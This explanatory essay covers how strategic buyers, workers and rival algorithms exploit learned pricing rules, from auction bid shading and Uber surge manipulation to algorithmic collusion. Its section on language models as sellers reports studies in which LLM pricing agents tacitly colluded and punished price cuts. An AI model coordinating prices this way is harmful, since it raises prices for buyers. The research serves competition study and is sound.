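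Another difficulty is that designers usually retrain on data from the people who are still there. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied what an app's existing users can reveal about its potential users when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the available data but fails for the wider population. They proved limits on the resulting error and found a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. Surprisingly, retraining on a sample that the predictions have already distorted can tighten these limits.

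### Bidding low to get a lower price later

If the drivers knew how the company sets the target, they would deliver fewer parcels this month to get an easier target next month. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) gives the example of a bakery that buys milk every day. If the bakery bids too little for several days and goes without milk, the producer may conclude that milk is worth less to the bakery and lower the price.

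This can happen even if every sale is strategyproof. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, describe a seller who has one item a day and sells it to that day's bidder if he bids at least her price. Bidders' values range from 0 to 1. She starts at a price of 0.5, then each day charges the price that would have earned the most from all earlier bids. Nobody can gain that day by misreporting. But a bidder whose value is below the day's price loses nothing by bidding zero, and one whose value is above it can bid exactly the price and still win. Both kinds of bid push later prices down, and the price may fall close to zero.

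The seller's algorithm works as intended. If a buyer who values the item at 0.8 refuses every price above 0.01, then 0.01 is the best price for the recorded behavior. Retraining has found a stable price, but the seller has lost nearly all her revenue. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) therefore measure her loss against what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, and call the shortfall *strategic regret*. It is a loss to the seller, unlike the regret of a bidder in a learned auction.

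The problem is more serious when the same people return often. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) contrasts eBay, where a typical buyer enters few auctions, with online advertising, where a few companies bid on behalf of many advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times. These companies have much more reason than an eBay buyer to care about future reserve prices. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers on search engines did bid strategically, and that this lowered the seller's revenue.

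Auctions are easy in one way, because a seller who knows nothing about her bidders can start with a second-price auction, in which honest bidding is best for anyone who doesn't look ahead. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) warns that a mechanism can also encourage people to lie or put in little effort from the start, which corrupts the data the designer learns from afterwards.

### How much a bidder can gain

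Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, calculated the gain for a seller who learns in two stages. She first runs second-price auctions with no reserve price and records the bids. She then treats the bids as true values and switches to Myerson's auction, the one that would earn the most from bidders with those values. There are $n$ bidders, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One of them multiplies his value by a number $\alpha$ every time he bids, and the others are honest. If $U(\alpha)$ is his average payoff per auction in the second stage, then

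$$\frac{dU}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=1} = -\frac{2^n - 1}{n\,2^{n+1}}.$$

This is the marginal value of raising his bids when he is honest, about −0.19 with two bidders and −0.05 with ten. It is always negative, so he gains by bidding a little less than his value. Cutting every bid by 1% earns him about 0.0019 more per auction with two bidders and 0.0005 more with ten.

With two bidders, simple arithmetic also gives the gain from much lower bids. If both are honest, each faces a reserve price of 0.5. There is a one-in-four chance that the strategic bidder's value is above 0.5 and his rival's is below it. He then pays 0.5 and gains 0.25 on average. There is also a one-in-four chance that both values are above 0.5. He wins half of these auctions and gains 1/6 on average, the typical gap between the two values. His payoff from honesty is therefore

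$$\frac14\cdot\frac14 + \frac14\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac16 = \frac1{12} \approx 0.083.$$

Now suppose he bids almost nothing, with $\alpha$ just above zero. The seller concludes that he is very poor and sets him a tiny reserve price, half of his highest bid. He meets it whenever his true value is above 0.5. He still loses to a rival who meets the rival's own reserve of 0.5, but he wins whenever the rival doesn't. This happens in a quarter of auctions. His value is then 0.75 on average and he pays almost nothing, so his payoff is

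$$\frac14\cdot\frac34 = \frac3{16} \approx 0.188.$$

That is 2.25 times what he would earn by bidding honestly. The figure is calculated, not measured in an experiment, and it leaves out what he loses while the seller is learning. In the first stage, an honest bidder earns 1/6 per auction, while one who bids near zero earns almost nothing. Near-zero bids therefore cost him about 0.167 per auction in the first stage and gain him 0.104 per auction in the second, so they are profitable overall only if the first stage takes up less than about 38% of the auctions. A seller who spends longer learning makes this lie unprofitable, but she also goes longer without a reserve price.

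### Attacking a learned auction

The calculation assumes that the bidder knows the seller will use Myerson's auction. Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues also simulated a bidder who doesn't know the seller's algorithm and finds good bids by trial and error, while she trains a neural network on his bids. With one item and one honest rival, scaling all his bids by the same factor raised his payoff from 0.083 to 0.169 and cut the seller's revenue from 0.417 to 0.304. A more flexible strategy raised his payoff further, to 0.181, but cut her revenue less, to 0.368, so her loss didn't simply grow with his gain.

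They then attacked RegretNet with two items for sale. One bidder scaled his bids and the others were honest.

| Bidders | Distribution of values | Bidder's payoff, honest | Bidder's payoff, strategic | Seller's revenue, all honest | Seller's revenue, one strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uniform | 0.149 | 0.306 | 0.882 | 0.696 |
| 3 | Uniform | 0.096 | 0.148 | 1.034 | 0.985 |
| 2 | Exponential | 0.504 | 0.574 | 1.481 | 1.443 |
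| 3 | Exponential | 0.249 | 0.294 | 1.804 | 1.801 |

With three bidders and uniform values, the strategic bidder gained 54%. The paper's introduction gives this figure for two bidders, but the detailed results show that with two he roughly doubled his payoff. RegretNet's training against lying doesn't prevent this, because it limits what a bidder can gain from a lie while the rule stays the same, and here he gains by changing the rule.

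The attack would be slower in a real market. In the two-item simulations, the researchers adjusted the bidding strategy over 150 rounds and retrained the seller's network every three rounds, or about 50 times. If a real seller retrained once a month, a bidder would need about four years to go through that many retrainings, unless he could practice on a copy of her system. The simulations also had only one strategic bidder, so they don't show what would happen if everyone shaded their bids.

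### Learning each bidder's price from the others

A seller can remove the motive to lie by ensuring that a bidder's bids never affect his own price. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, found that bidders bid less than the item is worth to them when a seller keeps updating one reserve price for everybody. If she instead bases each bidder's reserve price on the other bidders' past bids, she can earn nearly the highest possible revenue.

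This defense works only if bidders resemble one another. Suppose the woman with the bicycle has one rich neighbor, whose value lies between $0 and $400, and several others whose values lie between $0 and $200. If she learns the rich neighbor's price from the others, she will charge him $100, although $200 would earn her a third more on average when he is the only one to turn up. Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues point out that a well-chosen reserve price matters most in a market with one dominant buyer. The defense also fails if there are no other bidders to learn from, and Amin and colleagues report that a nontrivial fraction of auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder.

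Sellers have used rougher versions of the same idea. In a large experiment at Yahoo, researchers left out the highest bid in each auction when they estimated bidders' values. According to Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, the researchers did not formally examine the consequences. Other sellers pool data from different kinds of ads so that each bid has less influence, but the resulting reserve price may suit no single kind of ad well.

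A large sample also helps. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (2020) shows that a bidder who controls a fixed number of bids has less power to lower the learned price as the total number of bids grows. A larger sample helps little when one dominant buyer supplies a large share of the bids regardless of the total.

### Impatient bidders and slow updates

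A lie costs a bidder something now and pays off later, so it is less attractive to someone who cares less about the future. Suppose a bidder values a gain one round from now at $\gamma$ times the same gain today. Over a long series of auctions, equal gains in every round are then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a single gain today. Amin and colleagues call this sum his horizon. They found algorithms for which the seller's average loss per round shrinks to zero if the horizon is short enough compared with the number of rounds. They also proved that under any algorithm, the seller's total loss is at least proportional to the horizon. If the bidder doesn't discount the future at all, the seller loses a fixed share of her revenue forever.

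Some advertisers are impatient. An ad for a film is nearly worthless long after the release, and an ad aimed at someone who has just looked at a product soon loses its value. But a company whose only reason for impatience is a 10% annual discount rate has a horizon of about ten years, however many auctions take place in that time. Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues call the assumption that bidders are much less patient than sellers artificial.

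A seller can make use of whatever impatience there is by reacting slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, showed that if she waits $D$ rounds before using what she has observed, a participant will sacrifice at most

$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

in any round to mislead her, where 1 is the most he can earn in a round. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no delay, this limit is 100, which rules out nothing. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, it is about 0.004. If bidders are ten times as patient, with $\gamma = 0.999$, she must wait more than 12,000 rounds for the same protection.

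During that time she is using old data, so if the population really changes, the rule will stay wrong for at least as long as the delay. Slow updates weaken the main reason for retraining, and a seller has to judge whether her buyers are more likely to change or to manipulate her.

Releasing updates less often can also help when people only react. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a "lazy" approach in which the designer updates her model several times before releasing a new version. It cites work showing that learning can be more stable when the model and the population change at different speeds.

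### Noise and random prices

Huang and colleagues add random noise to the learning process, using privacy techniques from computer science, so that no single bid can change future prices much. They also have the seller occasionally post a completely random price. If a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.3, a random price between 0 and 1 has a 50% chance of falling between the two. When it does, he misses a purchase that would have gained him 0.25 on average, so the low bid costs him an average of 0.125 each time the price is random. A bid of 0.7 would cost him only 0.005. Bidders may still bid slightly below their values, but bidding far below them is no longer profitable.

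Random prices cost the seller money too. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random price earns 1/6 on average, while the best price earns 1/4. Using random prices in one round out of 20 costs her about 1.7% of her revenue. The noise also slows her learning. Under Huang and colleagues' guarantee, her total loss over $T$ rounds grows at most roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is a tenth of the maximum revenue after 10,000 rounds and a hundredth after 100 million. The guarantee requires that bidders are impatient or appear in only a small share of rounds, and that they can't see one another's bids and results. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021) studies a related family of noisy reserve prices and calculates how much revenue the seller loses for a given reduction in the incentive to shade.

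Huh and Kandasamy use secrecy instead of noise. Their seller learns only from a random subset of rounds, which she keeps secret, and posts a random price with probability $\epsilon$. A bidder doesn't know whether the seller will learn from today's bid, so he has less reason to give up a purchase today to influence her. Games like this can have several equilibria, and the guarantee holds in all of them.

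However, the guarantee takes effect slowly. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the unspecified constant in the formula is 1, the bound on the seller's loss drops below her maximum revenue only after about 270 million rounds. An advertising exchange can run that many rounds, but a producer who sells milk to a bakery once a day can't.

Participants can also manipulate a shared model directly. In distributed training, each participant calculates updates to the model from their own data, and some may send false updates to change the model in their favor. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes payments that make the gain from false updates shrink to zero as training continues.

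### Learning from patient buyers

Recent work has reduced what a seller has to know or give up. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) considers a designer who sees only a participant's reports and her own payoff, not his actions, earnings or true type. By delaying her use of his reports, she gets him to act almost as if he didn't care about the future. Her total loss then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, more slowly than in Huang and colleagues' auctions. This result, too, depends on the participant discounting the future.

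In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) lets the seller offer two levels of service. Suppose she already knows that a buyer's value lies between 0.5 and 1. She offers half of the service for 0.25 or all of it for 0.625. A buyer with value $v$ gains $0.5v - 0.25$ from the first offer and $v - 0.625$ from the second, so he chooses the full service if his value is above 0.75. She learns which half of the range his value is in and earns something either way, whereas a refusal at a single price of 0.75 would have earned her nothing. She keeps each menu in place for so many rounds that a buyer who chose the worse option to mislead her would lose more than he could gain from better offers later.

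With this method, the seller's total loss depends only on the buyer's horizon, not on how long they trade. Zuo also proved that no menu can do better by more than a constant factor. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) explains that with single prices, the best possible loss also grows with the number of rounds, but only as $\log\log T$. Since $\log\log T$ is only about 3 after a billion rounds, the improvement matters more in theory than in practice. The result covers only a single buyer whose value never changes, so it doesn't help a seller who retrains because her buyers' values have shifted.

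None of these methods protects a seller from a buyer who is as patient as she is. Economists have long known that her best strategy against such a buyer is to set a single price and keep it. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020) proved a similar result for repeated auctions in which each bidder's value stays the same. If the seller knows the distribution of values and it meets the usual regularity condition, no reserve price that responds to bids can earn more than a constant one.

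If the seller is unsure of the distribution of bidders' values, some learning can still raise her revenue. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh consider items that are either all high in value or all low, where the bidders know which but the seller doesn't. She starts with one reserve price and raises it permanently the first time anyone bids above a set threshold. A bidder who hides his high value gains only if none of his rivals crosses the threshold either. In their numerical examples, this rule earned up to 23% more than the best constant reserve price. Because the rule depends on competition between bidders, a seller with one patient buyer would do better to estimate the buyer's value from evidence he can't influence, such as market research, and then keep the price fixed.

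## Learned prices facing new buyers, workers and rivals

A fixed price gives buyers nothing to manipulate, but companies use pricing software so that their prices can change with the market. Buyers, workers whose pay depends on those prices, and rival sellers' software can all learn how the prices move. A price that is good for the company that sets it may be bad for everyone else, so its failure can be a good thing.

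### Reserve prices with real advertisers

An early large test of theory-based prices took place at Yahoo, which auctions the ads beside its search results. In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) used the theory of optimal auctions to set new reserve prices for a randomly selected treatment group, and left a control group at the old reserve price of 10 cents. Revenue rose substantially under the new prices, as the theory had predicted. This showed that reserve prices calculated from estimates of bidders' values could work on real advertisers, some of whom might have bid low to reduce future prices.

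*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a later field experiment in which optimized reserve prices raised a major publisher's revenue by 35% compared with no reserve. No reserve is a weak baseline, and a comparison with a single flat reserve would better show how much the optimization added. The paper also presents evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of views for a campaign to reach enough people. An advertiser who loses some auctions to a higher reserve may therefore bid more in others to make up the lost views. If so, the Lucas critique applies to these auctions too.

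### Coupons that teach buyers to wait

The best field evidence on shoppers comes from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For a month in March and April 2016, it offered discounts to randomly chosen customers who had left a product in their shopping cart for more than 24 hours. *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* reports that the experiment involved more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers, and that the discounts doubled sales of the promoted products on the day of the promotion.

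UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment* gives more detail from a working paper on the experiment, though it reports 1 million users. The median discount was 13%. Customers who received a discount were 116% more likely to buy, and those who saw it were 173% more likely.

In the following month, customers who had received coupons viewed 0.53% more products than the others. They also put 0.41% more of the products they viewed into their carts, possibly in the hope of another coupon, and paid 0.02% less for the same items. Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, told Olin Business School, "You're training the customers to be more strategic" (*Olin study*, 2019).

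These changes also affected retailers who had never offered a cart coupon. One seller's rule can therefore make another seller's buyers more strategic, and the second seller would not find the cause in her own records. Alibaba became more cautious about targeted promotions and chose not to expand the coupon program aggressively.

The effects on behavior were small, but a coupon can become unprofitable when only a minority of buyers exploit it. Suppose a retailer makes $30 on a product that sells for $100, so a 13% coupon cuts her profit to $17. Of 100 customers who leave the product in their carts, 10 would buy it anyway. If the coupon has the effect that Alibaba measured, 21.6 buy it, and her profit rises from $300 to about $367. Another 50 customers normally pay the full price at once. If a share $w$ of them learn to wait for the coupon, she loses $13 on each, and her gain from the coupon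 becomes

$$67 - 13 \times 50\,w = 67 - 650\,w.$$

The coupon loses money once about 10% of these customers wait. That threshold depends on the invented figures for customers and profit. With a normal profit below about $24, the coupon would lose money even if nobody learned to wait.

One month of coupons at Alibaba changed behavior far less than that. But a permanent program would give customers more chances to learn, and a shopping agent could leave products in the cart on purpose without its user noticing the pattern.

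Software can also help buyers when prices differ from person to person. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber's and Lyft's algorithms give different customers very different prices for the same rides. Suppose an app shows half its riders a fare of $20 and the other half $30. If a share $w$ of the second half use software to get the lower fare, by hiding whatever marks them as willing to pay more or by comparing quotes across accounts, the average fare falls from $25 to $25 - 5w. The riders in that half without such software still pay $30. There is little field evidence on how many buyers do this.

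### Drivers who switch off their apps

Workers can manipulate a price by changing the supply. Uber and Lyft add a surge fee to fares when too few drivers are available, and in May 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington described how they triggered it. According to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers would wait in a parking lot and switch off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. One driver said they did this five minutes before a plane landed and that the fee then rose by $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*). The drivers then switched their apps back on and took the higher fares.

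The drivers' account is anonymous, but price data support it. In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) recorded Uber's price estimates at the airport and found repeated short surges in the evening. The surges did not appear to correlate with the number of seats on arriving planes, so changes in demand probably did not cause them.

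Schröder and colleagues explain the drivers' incentives with a game between two drivers. Suppose the basic fare is $15 and an average of 1.5 customers want a ride. The surge fee is zero with both drivers online, $5 with one online and $15 with neither. A driver who has gone offline can return and take a customer before the fare drops, but a driver who stayed online gets the first customer. The table shows a driver's average earnings.

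| | Other driver stays online | Other driver switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $11.25 | $20.00 |
| Switch off | $10.00 | $22.50 |

Each driver does best by matching the other, whether that means staying online or switching off. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the drivers earn twice as much when both switch off. Drivers who can talk in a parking lot can agree to switch off together. A designer who tested this rule by letting one simulated driver at a time look for a better response would miss the problem, because nobody gains by switching off alone.

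Lyft warned that it could remove drivers who manipulated prices. Uber told Youn that the behavior was neither widespread nor allowed and that it had technical safeguards. Uber also capped the surge fee, but Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap is not an effective response. In the example, each driver would do best to stay online if the maximum fee were cut from $15 to $6 and smaller fees were cut in proportion. But if there are 1.8 customers on average, each driver does better by switching off even with the lower fees, whatever the other driver does. A cap can even encourage manipulation if high fares drive many customers away, because it removes the drivers' risk of ending up with no ride. Schröder and colleagues suggest giving passengers alternatives, such as shared rides or better public transport.

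It is harder to tell how common the practice is. Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found similar surges in cities including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. They could not see how many drivers were online there, so the surges suggest manipulation but don't prove it. Lior Zalmanson of the University of Haifa told Youn that his team had found some drivers trying to coordinate online in 2016 and 2017 to avoid certain areas. Maria Figueroa, a labor researcher at Cornell, told Salon (2019) that deliberate manipulation was possible but hard to prove.

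The details of Uber's algorithm are not public, so the drivers may have been exploiting a formula that people wrote. The same trick would work on a learned rule that raised fares when fewer drivers were online.

### Couriers who refuse low-paid orders

Two drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash noticed that when one courier declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started #DeclineNow, an online group that tried to raise pay by urging couriers to refuse any order paying less than $7, when the minimum was $3. By 2021 the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

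Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. There is good evidence that couriers tried to coordinate, but only weak evidence that it worked.

DoorDash discouraged couriers from refusing offers. It gave "Top Dasher" status to those who accepted at least 70% of them, and its app did not show the full tip in advance, which made it harder to pick out the best orders. Bloomberg News doesn't establish that the company introduced either policy because of the group. The minimum did not rise to $7, and drivers quoted in KQED's *why some doordash drivers are on strike* said it had later fallen from $3 to $2.

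The group also had to cope with the new couriers DoorDash kept attracting with bonuses. Suppose an order starts at $3 and rises by 50 cents after each refusal, so it needs eight refusals to reach $7. If one courier in ten accepts anything and the rest hold out for $7, the order gets that far 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). If one in five accepts anything, that falls to 17%. A platform can thus protect its rule by recruiting less strategic participants.

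### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Sellers' algorithms also face other algorithms, and in simulations they have learned to keep prices high together. In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020), two simulated firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, round after round. Nobody tells the algorithms to cooperate, and they can't exchange messages.

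A firm $i$ with price $p_i$ and product quality $a$ sells to a share

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

of the potential customers, where a smaller $\mu$ means that customers switch more readily to the cheaper product. In the standard setting, each unit costs $1 to supply, $a = 2$ and $\mu = 0.25$. The equilibrium price of a single round, which economists call the competitive price here, is then about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92.

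With 100 potential customers, each firm earns about $22 a round at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price can earn $41 in that round. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price, the firm that undercut earns about $7 more once, then over $11 less in every round that prices stay low. This threat can keep both firms' prices high.

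High prices hurt buyers more than they help the firms. By the usual formula for buyers' gains under this kind of demand, moving from competitive to monopoly prices costs the 100 customers about $39 a round, while the two firms together gain $23. A return to competitive prices is therefore an improvement for society, even though a designer working for the sellers would count it as a failure.

The firms use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit of every possible price after every possible pair of last-round prices. When a firm has charged $p$ after the prices $s$, earned a profit $\pi$ and reached the new prices $s'$, it updates its estimate:

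$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\Big[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the speed of learning and $\delta$ is the weight on future profits. At first the firms mostly choose prices at random, but over time they increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated this experiment with a range of costs. After training, the firms scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on a collusion index, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

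### A frozen algorithm meets a new rival

Each algorithm had learned against a single opponent, so Eschenbaum and colleagues froze algorithms from separate training runs and paired them with each other. The runs had the same costs and demand and differed only in their random numbers. Collusion vanished, and the firms earned competitive profits on average. More rounds of play did not restore collusion. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index was 72% lower on average than in training.

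The algorithms had become too specialized to the rivals they trained with. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish a price cut differently and return to the high price by different routes. When algorithms from different pairs met, they did not respond to each other's low prices as their training partners had, and they often became stuck at prices that neither had charged in training. By the seller's own standard, these learned rules fail when a single participant changes, even though the market stays the same.

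Eschenbaum and colleagues then found a way to make high prices survive by letting each algorithm see only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, the algorithms still learned high prices, and these hardly changed when a new rival arrived. An algorithm that can't see its rival's prices can't adapt too closely to them. The researchers conclude that authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, for example by choosing the same restrictions.

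### Algorithms that keep learning

Firms seldom freeze their pricing software completely. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the algorithms keep learning after pairing them with each other, collusion returned to a fairly high level, but only after many rounds. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, cite earlier studies in which this took about 40,000 rounds. If firms change prices every 15 minutes, as software on Amazon can, that is about 14 months. The original training of around 1.5 million rounds would take 43 years at that rate, so firms would have to do it in simulation.

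Luo and colleagues asked whether firms would choose collusive algorithms. They trained 1,000 pricing policies and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they resisted exploitation. Each firm then picked a type of policy and a learning speed, and met a rival it had not trained with. When the firms had equal costs of $1, in some equilibria they chose policies that reached roughly 50% to 70% of full collusion within 10,000 rounds, or about three months. This took less time than in earlier studies, probably because the learning speeds chosen were faster and the starting estimates more optimistic.

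Luo and colleagues found that collusion largely disappeared when one firm's costs were $1 and the other's were $0.80. The low-cost firm did best with a competitive policy that barely adapted, because it could profit from undercutting its rival. Calvano and colleagues found 76% of full collusion when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but both firms in their study used the same learning settings. Luo and colleagues' result is more relevant to markets where each firm chooses its own software, though they assume that each firm knows the other's costs.

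How often the same rivals meet also affects profits. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, randomly assigned pricing agents either to keep one opponent throughout training or to change opponents regularly. Keeping the same opponent raised average profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, and the effect was positive in all 20 comparisons. A marketplace that decides which sellers face each other could therefore lower prices by reshuffling them, but this isn't possible when location determines who competes, as with two gas stations on the same road.

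The effect occurred even when agents could not see their rivals' prices, so they could not have been punishing price cuts. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the agents' estimates rise together by chance. If one agent tries a high price, the other earns more then and becomes more confident in whatever price it was charging. Their tests of this explanation had mixed results. If this explanation is right, an authority that looks only for punishment will miss some high prices.

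### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a similar two-firm market. The models had no training in the game, let alone millions of rounds of practice, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. According to Arslan and colleagues, each model's price also followed its rival's previous price in a way that Fish and colleagues interpreted as reward and punishment.

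Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how such prices depend on who the sellers are. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, as the sellers and made them patient or short-sighted by telling them the period over which to maximize profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| A patient and a short-sighted model | 10% |
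| One model with less market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

High prices mostly depended on the sellers being similar. Prices fell when sellers had different goals, data or algorithms, but not when their models differed in size, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Adding a third seller slowed coordination but led to even higher prices, while five sellers had not sustained high prices by the end of the experiment.

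These results may not hold for every model. Keppo and colleagues found the same main patterns with GPT-5-mini, and found that instructions to avoid collusion affected behavior. Arslan and colleagues tested four small models with fixed and changing opponents. Two Qwen models charged more when they kept the same opponent and could not see its price, while models from two other families charged high prices in either case. Luo and colleagues found that language models that had colluded more in earlier games tended to return to collusion with new rivals, even after a rival had exploited them. A language model that carries its history into a new market may therefore be harder to disrupt than a frozen Q-learner.

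### Evidence from gas stations

The clearest sign of such effects in a real market comes from German gas stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study by Assad and colleagues of local markets where stations adopted pricing software. In markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose by 28% when both adopted it. Stations without a local competitor saw no change. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, these stations should have benefited too, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation.

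Keppo and colleagues note that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted such software, which fits their finding that dissimilar sellers struggle to coordinate. Economists still disagree about how large the threat is in other markets. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest it could be larger where competing firms buy their pricing software from the same supplier. The supplier could then train the software against copies of itself, so a firm's software would already have been trained against the kind a new rival uses.

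## Designing rules for populations not yet seen

Eschenbaum and colleagues' frozen pricing algorithms stopped colluding when they faced new rivals, because each had adapted to a single opponent. A designer who expects unfamiliar participants can choose a rule that depends on little information about people, train it on many different populations, or restrict it to a simple formula. Any of these may make the rule work less well if the participants turn out to be just as she expected.

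### Rules that need little information

When the highest bidder pays his own bid, Ben's best bid for the bicycle depends on what he believes about his neighbors and what they believe about him. Predicting the seller's revenue therefore requires assumptions about those beliefs. In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson criticized game theorists for assuming too much of this kind. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) quotes his view, which economists call the Wilson doctrine, that progress would depend on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rules of an auction can be common knowledge, but one bidder's estimate of another's wealth rarely is.

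Bergemann and Morris observe that theoretically optimal rules often depend on details no designer will have, so practitioners choose simpler rules that look worse in theory. They suspect that the theory describes the designer's problem wrongly. In their program of *robust mechanism design*, they make explicit what a model assumes everyone knows, weaken those assumptions, and work out which results still hold. For example, the famous result that first-price and second-price auctions earn the same on average fails if each bidder also has a rough idea of his rival's value.

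*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an extreme example of how much an optimal rule can depend on such details. Suppose two neighbors each value the bicycle at between $0 and $200, and their values are independent half the time and identical the other half. The seller charges the higher bidder his full bid. She also makes each bidder take a bet that pays him $200 if the two bids match exactly and costs him $200 if they don't. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on average, but a dishonest one is certain to lose it, so both bid honestly. The seller then collects $117 on average, which is the bicycle's full average value to the higher bidder.

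Suppose the values match only 40% of the time. Each honest bidder would lose $40 on average from the bet and gain nothing from the auction, so both stay away and the seller earns nothing. A plain second-price auction would still earn her $80. Economists devised such bets to expose a weakness in their models and did not recommend using them. But an algorithm that maximizes revenue in one simulated population could produce a similar scheme.

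### What another bidder is worth

The plain auction gives up some revenue when the designer's information is correct. Let the two neighbors' values be independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $200. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. A quarter of the time, both values are below the reserve and nothing sells. Half the time, exactly one is above it and the bicycle sells for 1/2. In the remaining quarter, both are above it and the winner pays the lower value, which is 2/3 on average. Expected revenue is

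$$\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac14\cdot\frac23=\frac{5}{12}.$$

Without a reserve, the winner pays the lower of two values, which averages 1/3. Setting the right reserve price therefore raises revenue by a quarter. But if a third neighbor joins the auction without a reserve, the winner pays the middle of three values, which averages 1/2. The seller therefore gains more from a third bidder than from knowing the exact distribution of values.

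Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that this holds generally. Under standard assumptions, a plain auction with $N+1$ similar bidders earns more than any way of selling to $N$ of them. Their proof uses *marginal revenue*, the change in a seller's revenue when she lowers her price just enough to include one more buyer. In the example, a bidder with value $v$ has a marginal revenue of $m = 2v-1$. A seller's expected revenue equals the expected marginal revenue of whoever wins, so the two auctions earn

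$$\mathbf{E}\big[\max(m_1,m_2,0)\big]=\frac{5}{12} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{E}\big[\max(m_1,m_2,m_3)\big]=\frac12.$$

The zero stands for the seller's option to keep the bicycle. The third bidder's marginal revenue also averages zero, because at a price of zero everybody would buy and the seller would earn nothing. But it varies, so the seller gains when it is high, and she can sell to one of the other two bidders when it is low.

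Bulow and Klemperer conclude that sellers will often do better to spend their resources on attracting bidders than on collecting information and calculating the best mechanism. The plain auction also has no reserve price to become outdated. If the neighbors' top value falls from $200 to $133, a seller who keeps a $100 reserve earns no more than one with no reserve. If the top value falls to $100, the seller with the reserve earns nothing, while the plain auction earns $33.

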